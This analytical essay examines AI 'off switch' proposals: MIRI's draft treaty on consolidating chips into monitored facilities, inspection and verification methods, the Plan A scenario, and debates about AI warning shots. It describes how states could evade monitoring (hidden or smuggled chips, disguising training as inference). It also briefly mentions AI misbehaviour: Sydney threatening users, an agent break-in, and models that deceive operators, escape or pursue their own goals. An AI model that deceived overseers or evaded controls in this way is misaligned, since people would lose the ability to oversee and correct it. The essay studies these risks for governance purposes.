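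They would also ban research that makes AI development more efficient, because algorithmic progress would otherwise weaken an off switch every year. According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, stopping AI development "gets harder every month", and the plans still available later would restrict personal freedom more and be more likely to fail.

In October 2025 Yudkowsky discussed the book on The Ezra Klein Show, a New York Times podcast. The episode notes described talk of an AI apocalypse as having become "a little passé" and pointed out that many people he had influenced had gone to work for AI companies. This fairly describes the political difficulty. By then Yudkowsky was also arguing for off switches, with governments tracking GPUs so that they could turn them off at any time.

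### What preparation is worth

The argument for preparing rests on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. A halt is expensive and may turn out to be unnecessary. By building a switch first, a government can spend a little now and take on the expense of a halt only if the danger proves real.

Some arithmetic shows how much this depends on governments noticing the danger. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe unless someone stops it, and a 50% chance that governments will recognise the danger in time. If they do, a halt works 60% of the time with a prepared switch and 20% without one. A halt that starts now, without waiting for recognition, works 70% of the time.

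| Policy | Calculation | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, unprepared | 10% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) | 9% |
| Wait, with a switch | 10% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) | 7% |
| Halt now | 10% × (1 − 0.7) | 3% |

Preparing cuts the risk by 2 percentage points (0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4). Halting now cuts it by 7 points from the original 10%, or by 6 points compared with waiting unprepared.

Engineers can improve the switch, but the chance of timely recognition limits how much good their work can do:

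| Chance of timely recognition | Gain from a switch that works 60% of the time | Gain from a perfect switch | Remaining risk with a perfect switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points | 0.8 points | 9% |
| 50% | 2 points | 4 points | 5% |
| 90% | 3.6 points | 7.2 points | 1% |

If governments have a 50% chance of recognising the danger in time, even a switch that never fails leaves a 5% risk, which is still worse than the imperfect halt now. A perfect switch beats the halt only if that chance is above 70%. The 60% switch would be worse than the halt even if governments always recognised the danger in time. Changing the initial 10% risk changes the size of these gains but not their ranking.

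It does change whether a halt is worthwhile. Suppose officials would also press the switch by mistake in 5% of cases without danger. A government with a switch would then order a halt about 9.5% of the time, while halting now makes the harm of a halt certain. Halting now reduces the risk by 4 percentage points more than the switch does. Ignoring the cost of the switch, halting now is worthwhile if the catastrophe would be more than about 23 times as bad as a halt, and most people who expect the catastrophe to be human extinction would probably accept that trade. Somebody who puts the danger at 0.1% instead of 10% would need the catastrophe to be about 2,400 times as bad, and could reasonably prefer to build the switch and wait.

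Campaigners face a different choice, because governments have to agree to a policy before it does any good. In this example, a halt now is worth 6 points and preparation is worth 2, so someone who can campaign for only one should choose preparation if governments are more than three times as likely to accept it. If the chance of acceptance were 5% for a halt and 30% for preparation, campaigning for a halt would be worth 0.3 points and campaigning for preparation would be worth 0.6. This is the strongest argument for the fallback, and it fits Barnett and Scher's admission that the will for a halt was missing.

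The example leaves out two opposing effects. Monitored facilities might make the danger easier to recognise, since inspectors would see more of what developers were doing. If that raised the chance of recognition from 50% to 60%, the gain from preparing would grow from 2 points to 2.6. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that stopping gets harder every month, a switch with a 60% chance of working today might have only a 40% chance when somebody presses it, and the gain would drop to 1 point.

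### Who else could use it

A system that can stop any large computer in the world would be very useful to a dictator. Whoever controlled it could shut off a rival's chips and leave their own running. Barnett and Scher reply that superintelligence will require some coordinated control over AI development in any case, and that an off switch built early by many countries is the least authoritarian way to achieve that control. All parties to a treaty would accept the same obligations and enforce them together. If the United States instead won an AI race and imposed a halt on everyone, it would hold that power alone.

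This is a strong reply to people who favour a national project, but a weaker one to people who would rather not build such an apparatus at all. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of bad lock-in as Mid for their own proposal, the same rating they gave Light-Touch. Elsewhere in the agenda, they write that centralised control of computing poses "a major risk of authoritarian control", and they list how to prevent it as an open question. Possible answers include mutual deterrence and rules that require several parties to approve each use.

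*If Anyone Builds It* gives a shorter reply, that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology. This is legally correct, but enforcing a ban normally requires police and prosecutors to pursue each offender, and they can refuse or lose in court. If chips need a licence to run, a few officials could stop all of them at once by doing nothing, so the safeguards have to be built into the design.

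The July paper's impact statement concedes that its measures would be a "significant expansion of international governmental authority over AI development", but argues that governments that wait until dangerous AI is widespread will need much more invasive measures, if any still work. This argument is persuasive for anyone who expects dangerous AI, but someone who doesn't would be accepting a real loss of liberty to avoid a larger one that may never come.

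### A reason to drive faster

The switch might also lead companies and governments to take bigger risks, because they would believe they could always stop later. In the example above, the switch cuts the remaining risk from 9% to 7%. But if this confidence raised the initial danger from 10% to 13%, the remaining risk would be 9.1%, slightly higher than without the switch.

Confidence in an off switch could also be misplaced. Manufacturers still have to harden chip-level controls, and Axios noted that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to ensure that every such chip had them. A minister could announce that the country had an off switch long before this work was finished, so it would be worth holding regular drills with real chips, real deadlines and published results.

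Complacency might also prevent a halt, if politicians who were close to agreeing to one settled for the switch instead. Even if building the switch removed all chance of an immediate halt, the world would still be better off with it, on the example's numbers, unless that chance had been above one in three. In 2025 the chance was much lower, so this version of the objection was weak. It would become stronger if public opinion moved a long way towards a halt.

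The concern that a switch would encourage racing is harder to dismiss. Companies were already racing in 2025 without one, which suggests that they didn't need the reassurance. But a government might, particularly if it wanted a national project and had to persuade voters that the project was safe. Barnett and Scher insist that the sustained, long-term halt is the key part of the switch and that emergency measures alone are not enough. Adopting only the emergency measures would give governments most of the reassurance with little of the protection.

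### A switch that nobody presses

Perhaps the most likely failure is that the switch works but officials never use it. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that "if the Off Switch is pressed too late, humanity loses", while false alarms could be costly. They have also found that evidence that convinces some people does not convince others. A government could therefore spend years arguing about whether a frightening incident was the warning it had been waiting for. People also disagree about how likely a clear warning is.

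One remedy is to agree in advance on red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours that trigger a particular level of the switch. Officials would then only have to argue about whether someone had crossed the line. Researchers could also stage safe demonstrations, for example by training a small model to deceive its operators, so that decision-makers see the problem before it is dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can draw the lines well. Asked on If Anyone Builds It whether the world can wait and see, they answer, "No. We don't know where the critical thresholds are." If they are right, a red line could be in the wrong place, and developers could lose control without having crossed it.

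Even if nobody used the switch, building it might do some good, because monitoring would help governments keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists. But the risk of losing control to an AI, which is the main reason for building the switch, would remain.

Another remedy is to make stopping the default. The operating licences that Petrie designed expire unless a regulator renews them, so chips would stop if officials failed to agree. That could save weeks of argument in a crisis. In ordinary times, though, officials would be renewing licences every few days for thousands of customers who had done nothing wrong, and after a year or two they would probably renew them without reviewing them.

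## November 2025 onward: how chips would be moved into monitored facilities

In July 2025, MIRI's researchers listed gathering chips into declared data centres among 35 measures a halt might need. In November, their team published a full design for it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty of fifteen articles and explains the choices behind each one.

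The treaty goes further than the fallback because it would impose a halt as well as consolidate the chips. But governments could adopt the articles on chips without the ban on training, and those articles are the most detailed public account of how consolidation might work. One reason the drafters give for consolidation is that chips in known places are easier to watch and disable, which would be true even without the ban. The drafters describe their numbers as best guesses that would need further study.

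### What developers could still train

The draft sorts training runs by the total computing they use. Anyone may carry out a run below 10²² FLOP without permission. A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first report the code, the data and the expected total computing, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The run may use only methods on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body can pause it if the model starts to show worrying abilities. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, though the technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

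Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the ban starts at about a twentieth of that. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the limit in about three days. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the drafters considered near the frontier in August 2025, used three times the limit. The drafters set the limit low because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will probably need less computing for the same result by the time a treaty takes effect. They cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which required naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below current practice.

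People could keep using existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published many of them openly, and no government could recall those. The draft instead forbids training any existing model with more than 10²³ additional FLOP, so ChatGPT would keep working but would stop getting much better.

### Why sixteen chips

Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they share a site, are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, or are networked by their owner to work on the same job. Without this rule, an owner could avoid monitoring by dividing a large cluster on paper.

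Some arithmetic shows what the limit achieves. Suppose an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and sustains 40% of that in practice. Sixteen of them then perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 6.4 × 10¹⁵, operations a second. At that rate they reach 10²² FLOP after about 1.6 million seconds, which is 18 days. The drafters assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which gives shorter times:

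| Limit | FLOP | 16 H100s, at the rate above | 16 H100s, on the drafters' assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training needs approval | 10²² | 18 days | 7 days |
| Ban on further training of an existing model | 10²³ | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| Ban on training a new model | 10²⁴ | 5 years | 2 years |

So the limit protects the main ban well. Few people would run a cluster for years to train one forbidden model, and the hardware would be out of date before they finished. The limit does much less for the other two rows. Someone who legally owned sixteen chips could, within weeks, complete a training run that needed approval, with no inspector present. Scher and colleagues accept this for the first row, because models trained with 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless. The second row is more troubling, since it concerns capable models that anyone can download. For small owners, that ban would depend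 on people obeying the law and on informers.

The limit also applies to each cluster separately. If sixty clusters of sixteen chips could work together efficiently, they could finish in one month training that would take one cluster five years. The treaty would therefore ban combining small clusters for prohibited training and restrict research into training methods that make this practical.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggested a limit of eight chips in their book, and the drafters say the technical body might have to lower their own limit to eight. This would double all the times in the table. Reaching the approval threshold would still take only about five weeks at the slower rate, and officials would have to find many more small owners.

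### Finding the chips

Governments would first require owners to declare every cluster above the limit. Officials would compare these declarations with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. If the two did not match, investigators could interview technicians, sales staff and the people who build data centres.

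The methods depend on the size of the cluster. Satellites and electricity data reveal the largest sites. For clusters of about 1,000 chips, the main methods are sales records, interviews and physical inspections. At 100 chips and below, the treaty would rely more on payments to owners who hand over their chips, undercover police operations and monitoring of the black market. Whistleblowers could help at any size, and the treaty would offer them protection and asylum.

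An appendix sets out a schedule that starts with the biggest clusters. The last column uses the drafters' own assumptions about speed.

| Clusters with more than | Deadline for locating them | Time a cluster of this size needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The deadlines roughly match the last column, so inspectors would reach a cluster just above each line before it could finish a banned run. A cluster just below a line would have more time before inspectors arrived. One with 900 chips could finish a run in about 13 days, but inspectors would have until Day 100 to find it. The treaty's main text is stricter than the appendix and gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster. The appendix seems more realistic, because the drafters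 expect that clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

Governments can carry out Day 1 only if they have done much of the preparation beforehand. The drafters expect them to be tracking clusters above 1,000 chips before the treaty takes effect, and to have storage sites, tamper-proof cameras and trained staff ready. Supporters of an off switch want almost exactly the same preparation, so a government that built the switch first could carry out the treaty faster.

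New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reported that fewer than 20 factories made cutting-edge AI chips. Under the treaty, monitors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and sale to installation in a declared facility. Any factory that monitors could not watch would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the treaty normally could not buy the chips or the machines that make them.

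Scher and colleagues disagree with people who would therefore ignore the old chips and wait for monitored ones to outnumber them. They argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world total. If a thousand chips are enough for a banned run, someone with a thousand unmonitored chips could do one even if other people own fifty million chips.

### What would move, and who would own it

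Consolidation would leave most chips where they are. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay in place, under their present owners, if inspectors could secure and monitor them. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into larger facilities. The appendix does not give a separate rule for those in between, but any site that inspectors could not secure would lose its chips. Because a few large facilities hold the great majority of AI chips, the drafters expect most chips to come under monitoring quickly, though most clusters would take longer.

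Owners of small clusters would keep legal ownership of their chips and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Governments could also offer to buy the chips, or attract owners with cheap electricity. If an American owner refused, the drafters suggest that the government could use eminent domain, its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes with compensation. Universities and small companies would bear most of the disruption, since Microsoft or Google would mainly have to accept inspectors.

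The treaty would then make it hard to move chips out. Each country would update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips, and the technical body would have to approve the transfer. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials had certified their destruction, because otherwise an owner could report chips as scrap and repair them later. Countries would also have to keep the number of sites small enough to monitor. The draft's example of an accessible site is one that inspectors can reach within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

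Moving small clusters might be a temporary measure. Regulators could govern chips anywhere if the chips had secure built-in controls, such as the operating licences that Petrie and CNAS proposed. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought good versions of these controls were two to five years away, and that engineers could fit them to existing chips in one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. They regarded consolidation as the only feasible method until then, short of destroying the chips.

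### What inspectors would do all day

Inspectors would begin by counting chips, checking serial numbers and installing cameras. Scher and Thiergart add joint control of the gates, so that nobody can carry hardware in or out unseen. These methods are familiar from nuclear oversight. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites worldwide, and the US government stations two resident inspectors at each of the country's commercial nuclear power plants.

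Finding out what the chips are computing is harder, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. *Mechanisms to Verify*, by Scher and Thiergart, compares several ways to tell the difference, assuming that a capable government is trying to cheat. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, calls computing hardware one of the most promising places to check what AI developers are doing.

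The simplest method is to read the code. This needs no new technology, but the code and the model's weights may be among the most valuable secrets a company or government has. Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures these secrets would be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons.

A second method is to repeat some of the work. The operator logs every job, and inspectors choose entries from the log, rerun them in a data centre that both sides trust, and check that the results match. In principle, the trusted data centre would report only whether the results matched. If 1% of the entries were false, inspectors who reran 300 entries chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false one. But somebody would first have to build a data centre that the United States and China both trusted with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

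The log would also have to be nearly complete. A site with 10,000 H100s, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, enough for roughly 126 banned runs. To show that none had taken place, the operator would have to account for more than 99% of the chips' time, or 99.9% at a site ten times larger.

Inspectors could measure power use and network traffic from outside to learn something about a job without seeing its code. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would be reliable by itself, because a government willing to train more slowly could make training look like inference. It would work better if inspectors first measured a permitted job while reading its code, then checked that the site's power use kept following the same pattern.

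Their most promising near-term method is to restrict the connections between chips. When many chips train a model together, they have to exchange large updates constantly, whereas a chip answering questions in text sends very little. Inspectors could divide a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still serve text to users, but the pods could not efficiently train one large model together. Inspectors could check this by looking at cables and networking equipment, which reveals far less than inspecting code would. However, services using images or video might not work, because they need to move more data.

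At the rate used for the sixteen-chip example, a pod of 128 H100s could reach the treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP threshold by itself in about seven and a half months. The 2024 paper gave 128 only as an example, not as a size designed for this threshold. Under the 2025 draft, inspectors would need either smaller pods, which might struggle to run the largest models, or a second check on what each pod was doing.

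Engineers might eventually automate more of the monitoring. One design puts a small, trusted computer next to the AI chip inside a sealed box that would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. The small computer could record the chip's activity or control which other chips it communicates with. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that a simple version that confirms a chip's location would take one to two years to develop, and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. Companies already sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI warns that a determined state might be able to train AI models on them.

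If none of these methods gives enough assurance, the draft requires the operator to switch the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. The permitted methods also include remote deactivation by the treaty's governing council. A monitored facility would therefore have a working off switch from its first day, even if that only meant a technician cutting the power while an inspector watched. This is the main thing consolidation adds to the fallback. It also means that a dispute over inspections could shut down services people rely on, even if nobody had shown that the site had done anything wrong.

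This assumes that inference on existing models is safe. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that the models of the time did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research themselves. They said it was unclear how hard inference would be to monitor, and that monitoring would become harder as models improved. Their judgement would need to be repeated for each new generation of models. If it no longer held, inspectors would have to examine what the models were being asked to do as well as whether anyone was training them.

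### How many chips could stay hidden

Large sites are conspicuous because they use so much power. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts before cooling, and 100,000 draw 70 megawatts. Satellites can detect the power lines and heat of such sites. But sixteen chips draw only about 11 kilowatts, which an ordinary commercial building could supply without anyone noticing.

Experts are less sure about cases between these extremes. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They suggest sending inspectors to places such as aluminium smelters, which use enough electricity to conceal a data centre. A year earlier, Scher and Thiergart were more pessimistic. They thought a state could probably hide AI chips among other computers or build a secret data centre, and that searching for buildings might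 be effective only if the sites of concern held more than 50,000 chips. They preferred to track the chips from the factory. The disagreement matters because a hidden site with 20,000 chips could finish a banned run in less than a day.

Tracking the chips requires good records, and smuggling has already made the records less reliable. The treaty's drafters estimate that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025, or 0.5% to 5% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of that year. The wide range shows how little anyone knows about the number smuggled. Even the lower figure is a serious problem for a ban this strict, since 1,000 of those 100,000 chips, gathered in one place, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days.

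Scher and colleagues worry less about smugglers than about a government that deliberately searches its own territory badly. They admit that it is a "significant challenge" to give other countries justified confidence that a government has no secret project. They would rely on intelligence services, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. As drafted, each inspection also needs the agreement of both the United States and China, so either could block a search of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but other countries would still not know whether the site held a secret project.

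The fallback can tolerate more uncertainty than the ban can. If officials use an off switch during an emergency at a known company, a few thousand missing chips elsewhere do not prevent them from stopping that company's models. Missing chips matter much more during a decades-long halt, because their owner has all that time to use them.

### From first declarations to a treaty

The drafters do not expect governments to sign all this at once. An appendix describes six possible stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

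1. The United States and China declare that they will not use AI for certain purposes, such as striking first at each other's power grids with cyberattacks. They begin to track chips and to develop verification methods.
2. Officials set up secure lines of communication. Each year the two governments confidentially tell each other where their data centres are, how large they are and what their most consequential AI systems can do. They also announce major training runs in advance.
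3. They negotiate the training ban and chip consolidation, and test the inspection methods on each other.
4. The full agreement takes effect, and other countries join.
5. Researchers use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world builds it, using the solutions they have found.

In this sequence, consolidation and the ban both come in the third stage. A country that stopped after the second stage would know more about its rival's data centres, but would not have moved any chips or gained the power to turn any off. Advocates of the fallback would need to separate consolidation from the ban and persuade governments to accept inspectors before accepting any limit on training. That might be easier because companies would lose less, or harder because a government would be opening its data centres to a rival without getting a slowdown in return.

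American rules in 2026 covered part of the first stage, for reasons that had little to do with superintelligence. In January the Trump administration attached conditions to its plan to sell certain AI chips to China. According to Astral Codex Ten, chipmakers have to verify their customers' identities, as banks do, and show that the customers verify theirs. They must also certify the physical security of the sites where the chips will be used, and send the chips to an independent laboratory for performance testing. These conditions and the pending Chip Security Act both concern exported chips. Neither would give the US government a register of chips inside the United States, where a consolidation programme would have to begin.

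### Plan A's looser version

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, offers a rival design. Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues set it out in *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They describe it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan but is not listed as an author, summarizes it in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

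Under Plan A, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all into licensed data centres called whitesites, which each side's auditors could inspect. The plan has no fixed ban like MIRI's, so companies would keep training better models there under a ceiling that both governments raised together. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when the models were about as capable as the best human experts, and spend roughly a decade using them to work on alignment.

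The rules on chips resemble the treaty's, but they fall mainly on large businesses. They would add to registration and inspections by requiring buyers to get permission before reselling chips and data centres to withstand cyberattacks. Data centres that trained models would also have to publish basic facts, such as the size of each training run, and be able to prove which code they were running. Cruder kill switches would be used until the software that lets either government halt the chips was ready.

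The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips and assumes that China would hide the rest. That would be 300,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, those chips would need a little over two hours to complete a training run of the size MIRI would ban, and about two days to repeat GPT-4's training.

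Plan A can accept the unaccounted chips because it calculates that a secret project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage over monitored developers, who would also be improving. The agreement is meant to have served its purpose by then. MIRI fears a misaligned superintelligence regardless of who builds it, so a lead over the secret project would not be reassuring. Under a complete halt, there would also be no monitored project to stay ahead of the secret one. The unaccounted chips are therefore more dangerous in MIRI's plan than in Plan A, which helps explain why MIRI's limit on small clusters is so low.

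The AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of success in its scenario, and concludes that cheating would not be worth the trouble. One reader objected that China might sign just to slow the United States down, and would gain from that even if its secret project failed. The objection has some force, because China starts behind in the scenario. But China would also slow its own declared projects, and if American inspectors caught it cheating, the United States could resume the race with the lead it already had.

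Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, disputes the claim that the arrangement would work without trust. He argues that each government would still have to trust the other's first declaration of what it owned, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the people who settle disagreements. He also notes that the plan's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as either not started or not on track. Alexander says the technology would take one to two years to prepare. Both can be true if somebody funds the work soon, and Alexander has recommended grants for it. If nobody does, the whitesites would open with little more than guards, cameras and a crude way to cut the power.

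In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, an author from Kokotajlo's team said that the document's Plan S, a stricter option that aims for a much longer delay, was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

### Would this need a surveillance state?

Critics who called Plan A a "global panopticon" were mostly worried about how governments would enforce it. Alexander accepts that enforcement can do more harm than the rule itself, as with the police raids and cartels of drug prohibition. He argues that this need not happen, citing the controls on addictive medicines. Xanax, an anxiety medicine under such controls, still costs about $14 a month, although he admits that the controls cause doctors and patients a great deal of aggravation and occasional severe shortages. Chip factories should be easier to regulate than drug factories because there are fewer of them and larger companies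 own them.

Astral Codex Ten also argues that people already live with more intrusive monitoring. Banks track ordinary purchases, and OpenAI staff once debated whether to report a user's violent messages to the police. As far as Alexander knows, none of the people alarmed by Plan A had commented on the January chip rules, which already went a substantial part of the way toward that plan. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but a critic could answer it by opposing all of these measures.

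Alexander says nobody would need a licence for a laptop or a phone. These devices have no chip as powerful as an H100, and Plan A estimates that a cheater would have to link 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train a single frontier model. No government could do that in secret. Readers of Astral Codex Ten replied that the plan considers restricting consumer hardware if demand for it grows quickly. Alexander concedes in his essay that if the world were on course to make about twice as much consumer computing power as it does now, governments might have to tax it or require manufacturers to redesign their chips so that they could not train AI. At present growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s, but an economic boom driven by AI could make that happen sooner.

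So his assurance covers the computers people own today and is weaker for the ones they might buy in 2035. MIRI's treaty has the same problem. Scher and colleagues say that if training methods keep improving, ordinary computers will eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them might be impossible and would in any case be wrong, so they would restrict AI research to prevent this. Plan A also tries to slow such research, but would require companies to publish what they find. Someone who opposes both limits on personal computers and limits on research would have to hope that governments never needed an agreement for very long.

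Another reader asked who would search for illegal data centres. They imagined the American government giving its immigration officers a larger budget and the job of finding them, alongside Chinese police who break down doors before dawn, and doubted that either force would try hard to avoid mistakes. A second reader on Astral Codex Ten replied that officers would seldom need to detain anyone, because they could turn off the machines and send the staff home. The first reader was more worried about what else such a force might do with the money and authority.

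This worry grows as the rules cover smaller clusters. Inspectors can watch a data centre with 10,000 chips without troubling anyone outside it. The undercover operations and informers in MIRI's draft are mostly for finding clusters of 100 chips or fewer, which hold only a small share of the world's computing power. A government that wanted an off switch for the largest developers could leave those clusters alone at first and avoid most of the policing. But a group with 100 chips could then finish a run above MIRI's limit in about four months.

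## Up to mid-2026: the case for and against waiting for a warning shot

Monitored facilities and chip licences are useful only if a government decides in time to switch something off. In the earlier option-value example, the chance that the danger would be recognised in time limited what even a perfect switch could achieve. People who worry about AI have argued for years about how high that chance is. They disagree about whether a visible AI failure will come before a fatal one, and whether governments would draw the right conclusion from it.

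They also disagree about how bad a warning shot has to be. A topic page on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that lowers later risk by making people more concerned. Most other writers mean something smaller, such as catching an AI as it tries to escape. A government that waits for a global catastrophe accepts mass deaths in exchange for better evidence.

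### Why waiting might be reasonable

A halt would certainly cause losses, while the danger it would prevent is still only predicted. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the same forum, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thinks governments may well have to do much more about AI eventually but wants "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". He also wants to know enough about the danger to write rules that would reduce it, and a government that acts earlier will know less about what its rules should target.

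Someone can hold this view and still want the means to stop. According to MIRI's newsletter *Announcing* (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development.

Waiting makes sense only if the evidence arrives before it is too late. According to older arguments about AI risk, associated with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it probably would not, because everything would seem fine until humanity had already lost. The forum essay gives several reasons why the evidence might come in time. Developers retrain and replace their models often, so a model with goals of its own might have to act clumsily, before it was ready. Capabilities are also uneven, so a model could be excellent at hacking but poor at judging its chances of success. And if progress is slow or stalls, weaker systems have more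 time to fail in public.

The essay claims only that a visible failure is more likely than people used to think. A footnote weakens the first reason, because a model that expected to pass its goals on to its successors would have no need to rush.

History also offers some support for waiting. In the early 1960s the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States, and Congress responded in 1962 by requiring drug companies to prove that their products worked. According to the essay, governments are often reactive by design, so they agree more readily to respond to a failure that everyone has seen than to prevent one that nobody has. OpenAI called the July 2026 break-in by its agents a "warning shot", according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). After the break-in, two readers commented that it seemed to be what the essay had described.

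### Why people might not recognise one

In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that the idea is circular because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If an AI tries to deceive someone and fails, one person sees a warning where another sees a minor bug that engineers can patch. A warning shot can't have done terrible harm, or people would call it a disaster. So someone who promises to take the risk seriously after a warning shot is only promising to do so once something convinces them.

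Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened its users in 2023. The threats were funny because Sydney could not carry them out. Microsoft patched the behaviour, people set Sydney's words to music, and later models picked up the persona from the coverage in their training data. By 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen was posting "FREE SYDNEY". Gwern compares this to normalisation of deviance, in which staff at a plant or an airline get used to small faults because none has yet caused an accident. When an accident does happen, investigators find plenty of earlier warnings.

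Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar process in *The Lemoine Effect*, on their book's website. The most easily alarmed person raises each alarm too early, and others rightly dismiss it. By the time the technology has improved enough to make the alarm reasonable, people have learned to ignore it. Yudkowsky and Soares named the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for saying that one of the company's models was sentient.

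Gwern's argument goes a little too far, because some near misses do change policy. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody, but it led American regulators to tighten their rules considerably. However, people already knew what a worse reactor accident would look like, and they have no such picture of losing control of AI.

Red lines agreed in advance would be one way out of the circle, but *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) warns that such criteria may systematically miss whole categories of incident because of how they are designed. A severity scale also has to rank a death against, say, the manipulation of an election, which is a political judgement. An official who relied on a badly designed list might react more slowly to an unlisted event than an official with no list.

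Loss of control may not look like a distinct event. The *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, predicts it would probably not happen overnight with "blinking red lights". *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* questions whether people who get their news from separate, personalised feeds would still hear a warning as one audience.

### Why the most dangerous system would give no warning

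In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not first make a clumsy attempt that gave people time to shut it down, so any warning will come from a much weaker system. They add that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so visible harm may stay small until shortly before it becomes total.

This view overlaps with the optimists', since both sides expect warnings to come from weaker systems. They disagree about how long the period of clumsy failures will last, and whether people will apply what they learn from a weak system to a strong one. Yudkowsky and Soares think people will explain each failure away. They imagine that if a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, companies would argue that the real problem was AI in the wrong hands, and that the world urgently needed better AI to defend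 against pandemics.

They also doubt that people could learn enough from a failure to fix the cause. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft and could trace the probable causes. Six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. AI companies cannot yet examine a model this way. Instead, they retrain it until the unwanted behaviour becomes rare. After a warning shot in AI, people could therefore have good reason to stop but still not know how to continue safely.

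### When a shock produces the wrong response

COVID-19 is their main example of a wasted warning. Before the pandemic, some biosecurity experts already wanted to restrict gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or contagious. Few laboratories do the most dangerous work, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider its benefits negligible. After COVID-19, experts could not rule out a laboratory leak as the cause. Even that possibility did not lead to a ban. In August 2025 the research was continuing largely unrestricted around the world, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect a ban has become harder to pass because the subject is now politicised.

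A shock can also push governments to do something they already wanted to do. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough officials already wanted one and had a plan ready. The same reasoning supports preparing an off switch before a crisis, so that officials have it as an option when one comes.

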